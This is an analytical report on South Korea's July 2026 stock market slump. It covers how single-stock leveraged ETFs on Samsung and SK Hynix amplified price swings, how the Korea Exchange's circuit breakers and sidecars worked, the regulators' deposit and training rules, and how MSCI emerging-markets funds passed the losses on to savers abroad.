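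The Korea Times' *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (2026) reports that a 36-year-old office worker named Jeong lost a year's salary in a month. Kim Hyun-ju's *They Said It Would Hit 5 Million* (2026) reports that a bank employee about to get married had put savings for a home into Korean technology shares and lost about 20 million won in July. Kim Han-kyung, a Seoul resident who first bought Korean shares in early May, told Lee and Cha that she had made herself a rule never to do it again.

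The Korea Times also cites a Citi estimate that Korean individuals lost about $38.7 billion on single-stock leveraged ETFs in a month. That is about 56 trillion won at July exchange rates, more than three times the Korean funds' combined assets at their peak, so it is hard to reconcile with their size. Adding the 7.34 trillion won that investors put in between mid-June and mid-July to the 7.7 trillion won drop in those assets gives a rough loss of 15 trillion won, or $10 billion. Korean investors also owned some of the Hong Kong funds, but those could hardly account for the rest. Citi's estimate may include losses on ordinary shares.

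### Did the funds make the falls worse?

The funds were very large relative to the amount of trading at the close. This is a better comparison than the total value of Samsung and SK Hynix, because most shareholders don't trade on a given day and the closing price depends on those who do. AMRO, a regional organisation that monitors East Asian economies, puts the funds' assets at less than 1% of the two companies' value. Before the launch, Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities expected that the funds' influence might be limited in the medium term, because the companies were together worth 3,100 trillion won (Digital Today).

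Jang's study seems to contradict this. It finds that the funds' trades in the shares averaged only 2.1% of daily trading in SK Hynix and 1.6% in Samsung, against Zhao's 22.4% for SK Hynix. Much of the gap arises because Jang and Zhao count different trades. Jang estimates that on 19 June the Korean SK Hynix funds bought 260 billion won of shares and 270 billion of futures, but the 2.1% includes only shares. Jang also leaves out funds abroad. Zhao's worldwide total peaked at about four times the assets of the Korean SK Hynix funds on 19 June. Doubling the 2.1% to include futures and multiplying by four to include foreign funds gives about 17%, and the larger price swings after 19 June could explain the rest. Zhao's broader count is better for judging the effect on prices, since dealers who sell futures or swaps to a fund normally hedge with the shares.

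The funds appear to have sold less than foreign investors. If the domestic funds had assets of about 10 trillion won on the morning of 28 July, the falls in Samsung and SK Hynix required them to sell about 2.8 trillion won that day. Foreigners sold a net 4.98 trillion. The two amounts probably overlap, because some of the banks that cover the Hong Kong funds are foreign and their sales would count as foreign selling. Foreign investors could also spread their orders over six and a half hours, while the funds needed to trade near the close.

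Trading moved towards the close after the launch. On days when the shares moved by more than 10%, the closing auction's share of trading rose from 6.6% to 9.1% for SK Hynix and from 5.3% to 8.9% for Samsung, according to Financial News (2026).

The KOSPI's record fall on 4 March came almost three months before the Korean funds existed, so the market could crash without them. But a war caused that fall, and the funds could still have made later ones worse. Jang's comparison of SK Hynix with Micron is more useful. After the funds launched, SK Hynix's annualised volatility rose from 90% to 101%, while Micron's rose from 85% to 126%. If the funds had been the main cause of the turbulence, SK Hynix's volatility should have risen more than Micron's. This is good evidence against blaming the funds for June's early swings, but the comparison ends on 19 June, before the record close and the July falls.

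Individual investors also offset some of the funds' selling by putting in new money, because a double-leveraged fund has to buy twice that amount of exposure. After a 10% fall in the share price, a fund with assets of 100 has to sell 20, but new investments of 10 would require it to buy 20, which cancels the sale. Jang found that Koreans bought these funds when prices fell and bought less when they rose, and Yoon found the same pattern in October. The offset was probably only partial, because the 7.34 trillion won that arrived over the month to mid-July averages about 350 billion a day, enough for about 700 billion of buying, while a 10% fall could require the funds to sell several trillion.

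Zhao's explanation depends on traders anticipating the funds' forced trades. When American chip shares fall overnight, traders can predict before the Seoul opening that the funds will probably sell at the close. Speculators sell in the morning and buy back from the funds in the afternoon. Their early selling deepens the day's fall, which makes the funds sell more. Seoul Shinmun's *Behind the Leverage Shock, Foreigners' 0.001-Second Trades* (2026) reports that foreign and algorithmic traders traded the leveraged ETFs heavily in July. This fits Zhao's account, but firms that keep an ETF's price in line with the share it tracks also trade this way.

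The funds' selling can also cause more selling. Woo uses an estimate of 0.24 for Samsung, meaning that a 1% fall leads to enough fund selling to lower the price by another 0.24%. That second fall requires more selling, and so on, until the total fall is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 1.3%. Other traders can reduce this effect by buying at the close. Earlier American studies mostly found small effects, and Zhao attributes the difference to the size of the Korean funds relative to the closing auction. Woo's test on American shares supports this explanation. Woo found no such spillovers among funds tied to bitcoin and two related companies. Those funds had to make trades of similar size, but far more shares change hands at the American close.

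In Zhao's model, SK Hynix's annualised volatility over the nine weeks after the launch would have been 100.0% if the funds had been tiny, compared with the actual 136.7%. A typical daily move would have been 6.3% instead of 8.6%. The extra swings cost the SK Hynix funds' individual holders 1.38 trillion won, or 17.6% of what they had invested. But removing the funds from the model hardly changes July's overall price fall.

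These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how far a large order moves the price, but the general result is convincing because it fits both the reversals Zhao measured directly and Jang's doubts. The funds made the worst days worse and the rebounds larger, while other sellers accounted for most of the month's loss. On 31 July, when Samsung and SK Hynix rose by 27% and 30%, the formula required the funds to buy exposure worth more than half their remaining assets.

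Share prices still moved sharply after the funds had shrunk. Daily trading in the funds fell from 12 trillion won to between 1 and 2 trillion after regulators tightened access, according to Herald Business. On 28 October, Samsung rose 9.01% and SK Hynix 10.89% on strong chip earnings.

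## Trading halts and the government's response

The Korea Exchange suspended computer-driven programme orders on 14 of the first 20 trading days of July, according to Moon Yi-rim's *A 4% Fall Is Nothing* (2026). On four days it stopped all trading in KOSPI shares. Over the same weeks, the government went from warning about single-stock leveraged ETFs, which it had allowed only that spring, to restricting who could buy them.

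### Circuit breakers and sidecars

The Korea Exchange's circuit breakers stop trading when the KOSPI has fallen by 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two halts last 20 minutes, during which investors can cancel orders but can't place new ones. Trading in futures and options linked to the shares also stops. After each 20-minute halt, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and fills them at a single price, so ordinary trading resumes about half an hour after it stopped.

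Each stage can happen only once a day. The second also requires the index to have fallen another 1% since the first halt. Neither of the first two stages can begin in the last 40 minutes of the session, which leaves time to set closing prices. The third stage, which ends trading for the day, can begin at any time.

A sidecar suspends programme orders for five minutes, while individuals' ordinary orders and futures trading continue. A 5% move in index futures triggers a sidecar on the KOSPI, but the Kosdaq requires both a 6% move in futures and a 3% move in the index itself.

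Some English-language Korean reports call a sidecar a "sell-side circuit breaker", as Financial News did in its headline for 20 July, when there was no market-wide halt. Circuit breakers respond only to falls, while sidecars work in both directions. Of the 43 sidecars on the KOSPI in 2026 up to 29 July, 23 stopped sell orders and 20 stopped buy orders.

### From the sidecar to the close on 28 July

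The KOSPI opened more than 5% lower on 28 July, and at 9:06 a.m. the exchange triggered a sell-side sidecar, which halted programme sell orders for five minutes. The Kosdaq sidecar followed at 9:14, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *'Black Tuesday'* (2026).

The KOSPI took a little over an hour to fall from there to the circuit-breaker threshold. The exchange halted trading at 10:13:43, with the index down 8.02% at 6,213.51, according to NewsTomato's *Circuit Breaker Triggered as KOSPI Plunges 8%* (2026). The halt and the auction after it lasted until about 10:44. By 11:05 the index was down more than 9%, according to Financial News' *'Black Tuesday' KOSPI Falls More Than 9%, Retreats to the 6,100 Level* (2026).

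The Kosdaq hit its own circuit breaker at about 12:01 p.m. In the afternoon the KOSPI briefly fell below 6,000 before closing at 6,023.66. A second-stage halt would have required a fall to about 5,742. The KOSPI didn't fall far enough to trigger one the next day either, when it was down 12.6% at its lowest.

### How many halts July had

The KOSPI had four full halts in July. The last column of the table compares the close with the index level when trading stopped. Figures marked "about" are calculated from reported changes.

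| Date | Halt began | Index at the halt | Close | Change after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | 7,404.48 | about 7,656 | +3.4% |
| 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | about 6,880 | 6,806.93 | −1.0% |
| 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | 6,213.51 | 6,023.66 | −3.1% |
| 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | 5,532.33 | 5,663.24 | +2.4% |

Bloomberg's count of four KOSPI halts is therefore right. A fund manager quoted by Reuters spoke of six or seven in a month. Six would be right if the count included the Kosdaq, which also halted on 28 and 29 July. The manager may instead have meant the total for the year. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026) counts the 7 July halt as the sixth of 2026, which makes the next one the seventh.

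Counts of the year's halts also differ. *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a report from the Yonhap news agency in the Korea Times, calls the halt of 13 July the seventh. A later Yonhap report in the same newspaper also calls the 28 July halt the seventh, and the agency's count was still one too low the next day. Moon, using the exchange's figures, counts nine by 29 July, out of 15 since the system began in 1998. The dates support Moon's total, with two halts in March, three in June and four in July.

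### Do halts calm a market?

Trading halts are meant to give frightened investors time to check the news and buyers time to raise money. But anyone who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold for a halt seems to pull prices towards it. In a theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who trade early to avoid a halt can make prices more volatile.

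A notorious case occurred in China in January 2016. The country's new circuit breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors who had been through the first pause had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed for the day. Korea's first two thresholds are seven percentage points apart.

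Critics in Lee Yeon-woo's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) similarly argue that investors may rush to place orders as futures approach the sidecar threshold, and that orders held back for five minutes can then arrive all at once. The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after its securities regulator found that trading halts could interfere with how prices adjust to news. Hong Kong lets trading continue after a sharp move in a major share, but restricts prices to a set band for five minutes.

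Trading halts did not reliably mark the bottom of the KOSPI's falls. On the four days with halts in July, the index closed above its halt level twice and below it twice. In June, it fell about another 2% after the halt on the 23rd and regained about 2% after the halt on the 26th. These prices don't show whether the halts helped, because nobody knows how far the index would have fallen without them.

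The KOSPI's fall on 2 July is one piece of evidence against a strong magnet effect. The index was already down 5.34% at 9:08 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI drops 5% below 8,000 on US tech losses* (2026), and closed down 7.89% without a halt. If investors had been rushing to sell before trading stopped, an index that close to the 8% threshold should have crossed it. But this is a single day, and the index could have crossed 8% in the last 40 minutes, when the rules don't allow a first halt. A proper test would need minute-by-minute prices and orders.

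The exchange triggered 26 sidecars on the KOSPI during the 2008 financial crisis and 43 in the first seven months of 2026. A 5% move in futures had become ordinary, so investors learned little from a sidecar. On both 28 and 29 July, the market kept falling after the sidecar until it hit the circuit breaker. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee Yeon-woo that some correction was inevitable after such an overheated rise, and didn't blame the mechanism.

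### Warnings about leveraged ETFs

Until 28 April 2026, a Korean ETF had to hold at least ten securities, with no more than 30% of its money in any one of them, which ruled out single-stock funds. The Financial Services Commission changed the rule from that date, and the first single-stock leveraged products began trading a month later.

The other main regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service, was among the first to criticise the leveraged ETFs publicly. Its governor, Lee Chan-jin, did so in June, according to *Mixed messages on leveraged ETFs fuel investor confusion* (Jun, 2026). On 22 June, the day of the KOSPI's record close, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn ran a headline about official regret over the approval and plans for separate measures. The Bank of Korea gave a sharper warning on 6 July.

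By 9 July the government and the ruling party were considering tighter ETF rules, including lower leverage, according to *Tighter ETF rules likely as gov't moves to strengthen investor protection* (Jun, 2026). On 15 July President Lee Jae Myung told the authorities to act quickly on the risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs (Park, 2026, *President orders swift measures on risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*).

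### The measures of 16 July

The Financial Services Commission announced its first package the next day. It suspended new listings of single-stock leveraged products and banned advertising for existing ones, both with immediate effect. The other measures needed changes to rules or to brokers' computer systems.

The most important measure was a higher minimum deposit. Individuals had previously needed 10 million won in an account to start buying the products, and could count 70% of the value of their shares and bonds towards it. The new minimum was 30 million won, or about $20,500, in cash. Brokers could no longer relax the minimum for experienced clients, and it also applied to additional purchases and to similar funds listed abroad. Existing holders could keep what they had.

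The commission also planned to raise the minimum purchase from one unit to 20 in November. For the largest SK Hynix fund, which listed at 20,000 won a unit, 20 units would cost 400,000 won at the listing price, still far less than one SK Hynix share. An extra hour of compulsory training would cover real examples of losses.

Investors doubted that the deposit would stop people who already traded with tens or hundreds of millions of won, according to Financial News (2026). The commission expected the deposit to shrink the market for these products from about 12 trillion won to 4–5 trillion, but did not publish its detailed calculation.

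The Bank of Korea raised its policy rate to 2.75% on the same day. This makes borrowing to buy shares more expensive, but not by enough to matter much to someone trading for a few weeks. Each quarter of a percentage point adds 15,000 won a year to the interest on the 6 million won margin loan in the earlier example, if the broker passes it on in full. By comparison, the investor loses 100,000 won if the 10 million won of shares falls by 1%.

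### The apology and the second package

On 24 July the commission brought the deposit rule forward from August to 31 July (*FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products*, 2026). Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, met brokers and fund managers on 28 July and suggested limiting single-stock leveraged ETFs to 20% of an individual's investments.

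Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol apologised in parliament the next day, as the market fell again. He said the authorities should have examined the products more carefully before their launch. Lee Jongwook, an opposition lawmaker, told him that "the country has turned into a casino", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

Koo met the governor of the Bank of Korea and the heads of the financial regulators that night. In a statement, they promised to limit each investor's holdings, raise trading costs and make practice trading compulsory. They did not say how much costs would rise, and they mentioned a limit of 20% of an investor's portfolio only as an example, Hunter and colleagues reported. Under that limit, an investor would have lost at most about 6% of their portfolio on a double-leveraged SK Hynix fund on 28 July, when the shares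 fell 14.65%.

The ministers also wanted a legal basis for emergency measures, citing Hong Kong's system of flexible leverage. Creating that legal basis meant amending the Capital Markets Act, according to IANS's *Measures to cool leveraged ETF market to come 'as early as possible'* (2026).

| Measure | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of new listings; advertising ban | 16 July | 16 July |
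| Deposit of 30 million won in cash | 16 July | 31 July |
| Three hours of training instead of two | 16 July | By 19 August |
| Smaller permitted gap between an ETF's price and the value of its assets | 16 July | 19 August |
| Minimum purchase of 20 units | 16 July | Planned for November |
| Practice trading | 29 July | 19 August |
| Limit on each investor's holdings | 29 July | No date given |
| Higher trading costs | 29 July | No date given |
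| Legal basis for emergency measures | 29 July | Needed a change in the law |

New investors must practice trading on the exchange's free simulator for at least an hour a day on five separate days. The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) lists this condition along with the deposit and the training. The list does not include a limit on holdings or higher trading costs.

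Fund managers and brokers also agreed on voluntary steps, including spreading the funds' daily rebalancing trades over the session and the period after the close, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Investment Industry Launches Voluntary Measures for Stable Single-Stock Leverage*. Spreading out the trades addresses the pressure on closing prices more directly than a deposit does. But a fund that trades at 2 p.m. doesn't yet know the closing price, so it may miss its target of twice the day's return.

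### What the deposit rule did

Trading in the products fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July, the day before the rule took effect, to 0.7 trillion on 11 August. Investors also withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August. The fall in trading slightly overstates the rule's effect, because a panic had made trading unusually heavy on 30 July. But at the end of August, volume was still only one-nineteenth of its level before the restrictions, according to Financial News' *Targeting 'Samsung Electronics', Leverage Frenzy Crashes Over 30 Million Won Barrier* (2026).

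Financial News found some investors switching to leveraged funds that follow an index and to leveraged products abroad. A leveraged fund on the KOSPI 200 still gives its owner a large position in Samsung and SK Hynix, but its trades are spread over many more stocks.

### Too late, or too loud?

Critics usually say the government acted too late. More than five weeks passed between the first public warnings and the deposit rule. Financial News (2026) complained in July that the steps most likely to reduce demand were three weeks to four months away. The commission brought the deposit rule forward, which suggests that its original timetable was too slow.

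Lee Chan-jin told a parliamentary audit in October that his agency had sped up its reviews of single-stock leveraged ETFs to meet the commission's policy schedule, according to Jun (2026), in *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*. It was still unclear who had set that schedule and why.

Earlier restrictions would probably have saved many households money. They would have helped the KOSPI less, because in Zhao's model the funds account for little of its total fall in July.

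Lee Eog-weon warned on 16 July that stopping all trading in the funds might have worse side effects than the problem itself, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. Holders would have been unable to sell, while the funds would still have had to trade Samsung and SK Hynix shares every day to keep their leverage constant. The funds would also have lost the money from investors buying after a fall, which had been offsetting some of the funds' selling.

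That last problem applies to the deposit rule too, and it gives some support to the view that talk of regulation itself caused selling. Traders who expect fewer people to buy leveraged funds also expect less buying of SK Hynix, and may sell its shares before the rule is in place. The timing is suggestive, since the KOSPI fell 10% the day after the reports of official regret on 22 June, and 6.37% the day after the president's order.

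But both falls had other reported causes, and officials commented on these funds so often between late June and the end of July that some comments were bound to come just before a bad day. Individuals kept putting money into the funds until at least mid-July, so the warnings don't seem to have frightened them. On 31 July, when the strictest rule took effect, the KOSPI had the largest gain in its history.

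## How emerging-market funds carried the losses

Savers outside South Korea could lose money on SK Hynix in July without knowing they held it, through funds that tracked the MSCI Emerging Markets Index. South Korea made up 23.72% of the index and Taiwan 27.34% at the end of June, according to justETF's *Top MSCI Emerging Markets ETFs* (2026).

South Korea is a rich country, but MSCI's categories also depend on how easily foreigners can trade. In June, MSCI kept the country in the emerging group because of unresolved problems with foreign access, including limits on converting the won (Cheng, 2026, *MSCI keeps Korea as emerging market*). FTSE Russell, a rival index company, classes South Korea as a developed market. A fund that copies FTSE's emerging index therefore owns no Samsung or SK Hynix shares, although its name may be almost the same as that of a fund that copies MSCI's.

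MSCI weights each company by the value of the shares that investors can freely trade, which excludes, for example, large stakes that a founding family or a government keeps. Countries have no fixed quotas, so when Korean shares rose faster than Brazilian or Chinese ones, Korea's weight in the index grew automatically. By the end of June, the Johannesburg saver had about eight times as much money in Korean companies as in South African ones.

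### The weights of the three chipmakers

The largest companies in the index are TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

| Date (2026) | TSMC | Samsung | SK Hynix | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 14.46% | 7.78% | 6.60% | 28.8% |
| 30 June | about 15.0% | about 8.1% | about 7.6% | about 30.8% |
| 31 August | 15.14% | 7.20% | 5.48% | 27.8% |
| 30 October | 15.87% | 6.99% | 5.20% | 28.1% |

MSCI (2026) published the weights for May, and later MSCI factsheets give those for August and October. The June row is an estimate based on iShares (2026), which lists the holdings of a fund that follows the same index without China. China was 19.03% of the full index, so multiplying each holding by 0.81 gives its weight in the full index. Samsung's preferred shares add another 0.9 percentage points.

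In mid-July, Outlook Business cited figures from DSP, an Indian fund company, in which the three companies made up almost 30% of the index. They had contributed nearly 18 percentage points, or about 72%, of its gain for the year, which implies a total gain of 25%. MSCI's returns give about 24% for the first half of the year, so DSP's figures probably date from near the index's peak.

Reuters' *Emerging markets get a hard lesson in tech hype* reported in August that nine companies made up more than 40% of the index. That figure fits the end of June better than the end of August, when even the ten largest holdings added up to only 37.5% because SK Hynix's share had shrunk.

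### What 10,000 dollars lost in July

Foreign owners of Korean shares lost less than Koreans did, because the won recovered. Cambridge Associates' *Last Month at a Glance* (2026) reports that the MSCI Korea Index fell 23.7% in won, while MSCI reports a fall of 17.11% in dollars. The gap implies that the won gained about 8.6% against the dollar. For a dollar investor, Samsung's 21.4% fall in Seoul was therefore about 14.6%, and SK Hynix's 35.7% fall was about 30%.

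TSMC's fall has to be inferred from its weight in the Taiwanese market. The MSCI Taiwan Index lost 5.80% in dollars in July, while TSMC's share of the index rose from about 55% to 58.07% on 31 July, according to MSCI. TSMC can therefore have lost only about 1%.

The table divides up $10,000 that a saver held on 30 June in a fund that copied the index exactly.

| Part of the fund | Value on 30 June | Change in July | Gain or loss |
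|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $1,504 | about −1% | −$15 |
| Samsung | $814 | −14.6% | −$119 |
| SK Hynix | $763 | −30% | −$230 |
| Other Taiwanese companies | $1,230 | −12% | −$144 |
| Other Korean companies | $795 | −7% | −$57 |
| China | $1,903 | +9.0% | +$171 |
| All other countries | $2,991 | +3% | +$91 |
| Whole fund | $10,000 | −3.03% | −$303 |

The three chipmakers cost the saver about $364, more than the fund lost as a whole. Nearly all of that loss came from the two Korean companies. SK Hynix caused almost twice as much of it as Samsung, despite being a slightly smaller holding. TSMC, by far the biggest holding, caused very little.

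These month-end values make the result look better because they include the KOSPI's record gain on 31 July. The day before, the saver was down more than $600 on Samsung and SK Hynix.

The loss also depended on the saver's currency. *A monthly outlook for emerging markets* (Sehgal, 2026) reports that the index lost 4.41% in sterling, so £10,000 became £9,559. Three European funds that track the index lost between 3.8% and 3.9% in euros.

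Reuters calls the index a "$1.8 trillion" benchmark. That figure must be the money invested to match or beat the index, since the shares in the index were worth about $12 trillion. If all $1.8 trillion had been invested at index weights, its owners would have lost roughly $63 billion on Samsung and SK Hynix in July.

Most investors in these funds could afford the July losses. Someone who had invested $10,000 at the start of the year had about $12,400 at the end of June and still had about $12,030 at the end of July. Someone who bought in late June, after the rally, had no earlier gains to offset the loss.

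Savers in funds that excluded China did worse than those in funds tracking the full index. China's 9% gain did the most to offset the Korean losses, and without China the index would have fallen about 5.9% in July, almost twice as much as it did. Some investors exclude China to avoid political risk, but in the summer of 2026 this meant holding 38% of their money in three chipmakers.

### Managers who tried to own less

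An index fund holds whatever the index holds. An active manager can own less of a company than the index does (be "underweight"), but an underweight holding in a very large company is still a big one. *Funds fret over US$4.4 tril AI trio's grip on emerging markets*, by Makol, Gokoluk and Wilson, reported that in July SK Hynix was among both the largest underweights and the top holdings of an emerging-markets fund at the US firm GMO. A fund with 5% in SK Hynix, against 7.6% in the index, would have lost 1.5% of its assets on that stock alone.

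Holding no chipmaker shares would have protected the fund in July, but it would have ruined the manager's results in the months before. Spiro (2026), in *Emerging markets have a concentration problem*, argues that even investors who are nervous about the chipmakers can't ignore them. William Lam of Invesco cut back more than most. By mid-July he had reduced one Asian fund's Samsung holding by more than 60% since the start of the year and put the money into Korean companies outside technology.

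Trustnet found that only 35.8% of active emerging-market funds on sale in Britain beat the index in July, even though the most crowded shares fell that month. Over the previous twelve months, 61.2% had beaten it.

The Swedish manager East Capital says in its *Market comment on July 2026* (2026) that it had been selling one fund's most volatile technology shares since April and held only slightly more in memory makers than the index did. The fund still trailed its benchmark by about four percentage points between 30 June and 3 August. Korea accounted for less than half a point of that gap, and China for more than one, because the fund owned too little of the banks and online retailers that were rising. Taiwan accounted for over two points, mainly through smaller suppliers to the AI industry, which could expose a fund to the sell-off even if it avoided the best-known companies.

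### Limits on a single holding

Several rules limit how much a fund can put into one company. The previous limits on American and European index funds matter less here than those on active funds. In Europe, an active fund sold to the public usually can't keep more than 10% of its assets in one company, and its holdings above 5% each can't total more than 40% of its assets.

A rising price can push a holding over such a limit even if the manager buys nothing. Suppose a $100 million fund holds $8 million of SK Hynix, and the share price doubles while nothing else changes. The fund is now worth $108 million and the holding $16 million, or 14.8% of the fund. A 10% limit allows $10.8 million, so the manager has to sell $5.2 million, about a third of the shares, even if they still look promising.

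Foreign investors took more than $100 billion out of South Korea and $44 billion out of Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to JPMorgan figures in the Reuters report. Reuters links the withdrawals to these limits, after Samsung rose about 500% and SK Hynix about 1,100% over twelve months.

The limits probably explain only part of the $100 billion, and Reuters gives no breakdown. At the end of June, Samsung, including its preferred shares, made up about 9% of the index and SK Hynix under 8%, so a general emerging-markets fund that held both at index weight had less than 10% in each. The limit mainly affected managers who had bet on the two companies early and held more than their index weight, and funds that invest only in Asia's emerging markets, where Samsung's weight would have been close to 11%.

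American rules were stricter as written. In a fund that calls itself "diversified", holdings that each exceed 5% of assets must together stay below 25%, as iShares explains. The three chipmakers together passed 25% of the full index before the end of May. But iShares reserves the right to let its fund become non-diversified when share prices alone cause the breach, so the rule did not force that fund to sell.

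Funds that invest only in Korea had less freedom. Many American ones follow a capped version of the MSCI Korea Index, designed to meet US tax rules. On 30 October, Samsung made up 35.54% of the ordinary index and 23.26% of the capped one. Whenever Samsung outperforms other Korean shares, a fund that follows the capped index has to sell some of its Samsung shares at the next review.

Much of the remaining selling must have been by choice. Lam cut back at Invesco because of a judgement about risk, and many investors would take some profit on a share that had risen twelvefold. The $100 billion of sales was also small compared with the gains. It equalled about 3% of the end-of-June value of the Korean shares in MSCI's index, which had more than doubled in dollars since the start of the year.

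Whatever their reasons, foreign funds sold near high prices, and Korean households did much of the buying. Those households, instead of savers abroad, therefore bore part of July's loss. The limits can't have caused July's selling. When a share price falls, a fund's holding moves further below its limit, so a fund that had been selling SK Hynix to comply could stop.

### Foreign selling in July

Foreign investors sold a net $25.48 billion of shares in seven Asian markets in July, the ninth straight month of net selling, according to LSEG data in *Taiwan, South Korea drive Asian equity outflows in July* (Dogra, 2026). Net sales in Taiwan were $22.95 billion, nearly three times as much as in June. Net sales were $6.26 billion in South Korea and $12 million in Vietnam. Foreigners were net buyers in Thailand ($1.46 billion), Indonesia ($88 million), the Philippines ($69 million) and India.

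Foreigners bought 7.22 trillion won (about $5 billion) of KOSPI shares on 31 July, which reduced their net sales for the month from around $11 billion the evening before. Even the earlier figure was only half of the Taiwanese total.

Net buying in Thailand suggests that fund managers were mostly moving money between countries, while their own clients stayed. When savers withdraw money from an emerging-market index fund, the fund has to sell some of everything it owns. For every $100 they take out, it sells about $27 of Taiwanese shares, $24 of Korean shares and $1 of Thai shares. A rush out of these funds would therefore have pushed down share prices in Bangkok as well as Seoul. Makol and colleagues provide some limited evidence that clients stayed. They wrote on 13 July that a $25.4 billion active fund run by Avantis had just had its largest weekly inflow in four months.

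### Why Taiwan fell less

Taiwan had heavier selling than Korea on any measure. Its July outflow equalled about 0.7% of the value of the Taiwanese shares in MSCI's index, compared with about 0.2% for Korea. Yet the Korean index fell 17.1% in dollars, while the Taiwanese index fell 5.8%.

Most of the difference comes from the largest companies. Without TSMC, the Taiwanese part of the index fell about 12%. Without Samsung's ordinary shares and SK Hynix, the Korean part fell about 7% in dollars, or around 14% in won. Smaller companies had similarly bad months in both markets, but Korea's two largest companies fell 15% and 30%, while TSMC barely moved.

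A second MSCI index supports this reading. The MSCI Taiwan Leaders 50 Select Index holds many of the same companies but gives TSMC a weight of only 42.88%, and it fell 7.73%. By the same arithmetic, an American-style capped index, in which TSMC was about 21% at the end of June, would have lost between 9% and 10%. The cap protects savers from relying on one dominant company, but it hurt them that month because TSMC was the safest stock in the market.

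Much of July's bad news was about memory, which helps explain why TSMC held up. A fall in DRAM prices would not reduce what TSMC charges for making a processor. East Capital says some investors expected memory prices to rise by only 15 to 20% in the third quarter, below the 25 to 30% that most analysts had forecast. But doubts about data-centre spending applied equally to TSMC, and its shares fell almost 14% at one point after late June.

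Korea and Taiwan also differed in debt. Saurabh Jain of SMC Global Securities told Outlook Business that Taiwan's risk came from high valuations and reliance on one company, while Korea had large household and corporate debts as well. Taiwan had nothing as large as Korea's leveraged funds on two shares, but its investors had borrowed too. Margin loans there fell sharply in July, and East Capital blames forced sales for some of the worst falls among smaller companies.

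Yageo, a Taiwanese maker of capacitors, lost more than half its value in the month, although its second-quarter profit had risen 88%. One broker cut its target price by 34% while raising its 2027 profit forecast by 5%, because it now assumed investors would pay 25 times earnings instead of 40.

Valuation is a poor explanation for why Korean stocks fell more than Taiwanese stocks, because the Taiwanese market was more expensive. At the end of July, MSCI's Taiwan index traded at almost 20 times expected earnings for the next year, while its Korea index traded at just over five times.

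Demand for shares also differed between Taiwan and Korea. In Taiwan, investors bought $23 billion of shares from foreigners at prices not far below June's. In Korea, households bought far less in July than in the two months before, so a much smaller amount of foreign selling was enough to push the market down a long way.

### Markets outside the chip trade

Japan's broader market helped it absorb a steep fall in AI shares. Schroders' *Monthly markets review* (2026) describes gains in banks, which benefited from rising interest rates, and in trading houses and carmakers. Japanese shares as a whole lost only 1.0% in yen, while chip shares around the world lost 13.2%.

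The MSCI ASEAN Index, which covers Southeast Asia's larger markets, had gained 5.8% for the month by 25 July, while MSCI's Asia-Pacific index had lost almost 4%, according to RYT9's *Investors Flee AI Share Volatility* (2026). That put Southeast Asia on course for its biggest lead over the wider region in more than twenty years. Thai shares were up about 30% for the year, which RYT9 attributes to hopes of political stability.

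Fidelity International, BNP Paribas Asset Management and Citigroup were among those that had cut back on Korean and chip shares and added Chinese ones, according to the same report. The money went to banks, consumer goods makers and Chinese internet companies. China benefited most among the large emerging markets, gaining 9.0%, according to RisCura's *Emerging Markets update*. Chinese chip and hardware shares still fell hard, so investors were avoiding the chip and hardware industry more than Korea itself.

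Some gains had causes other than investors leaving chips. Oil rose by 36% in July as the war with Iran flared up again, and RisCura attributes some of Latin America's strength to higher prices for copper and other commodities. Indonesia also doesn't fit a simple account of money moving to safety. Investors were reportedly showing new interest in it, but the net inflow was tiny, and its MSCI index was down 33% in euros for the year by mid-September.

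Savers in an emerging-markets fund gained little from the rise in Southeast Asian stocks. Thailand was about 1% of MSCI's emerging-markets index, so a 10% gain there would have added only $10 to a $10,000 holding. Singapore is in the ASEAN index but isn't in the fund because it counts as a developed market.

### Do emerging markets still diversify a portfolio?

MSCI's head of research, Ashley Lester, told Reuters that emerging markets were "not really a source of diversification anymore", because the AI hardware companies had become so large. A chart MSCI published on 5 August seems to suggest the opposite. In MSCI's *Emerging markets are becoming less correlated* (2026), the average correlation between the monthly returns of eight large emerging markets is 0.36 over the past five years, down from 0.53 over the previous five.

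The chart and Lester's point can both be true, because the chart compares emerging markets with one another, while Lester was talking about what an emerging-markets fund adds to a saver's other investments. Eight countries make 28 pairs, and each pair counts equally in the chart's average. Korea and Taiwan form one of those pairs, but together they were 51% of the index. Thailand and Brazil can move differently from other markets without much effect on the fund. The chart's data also stop in June, before the sell-off.

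July's returns support the chart for individual countries and Lester for the fund as a whole. An investor with $10,000 in the fund lost about $565 on Korea and Taiwan and earned back $262, a little under half, on the rest. That left a 3% loss in a month when developed markets gained 0.5%. East Capital, which sells an emerging-markets fund, calls China's gain a reminder that the asset class is still diversified. Someone who already owned American technology shares and wanted protection from a fall in AI shares would have done better in Britain, where shares rose 3.9% in local currency. Developed markets outside the United States gained 2.1% in dollars, according to Janus Henderson's *Market moves themes that mattered July 2026* (2026).

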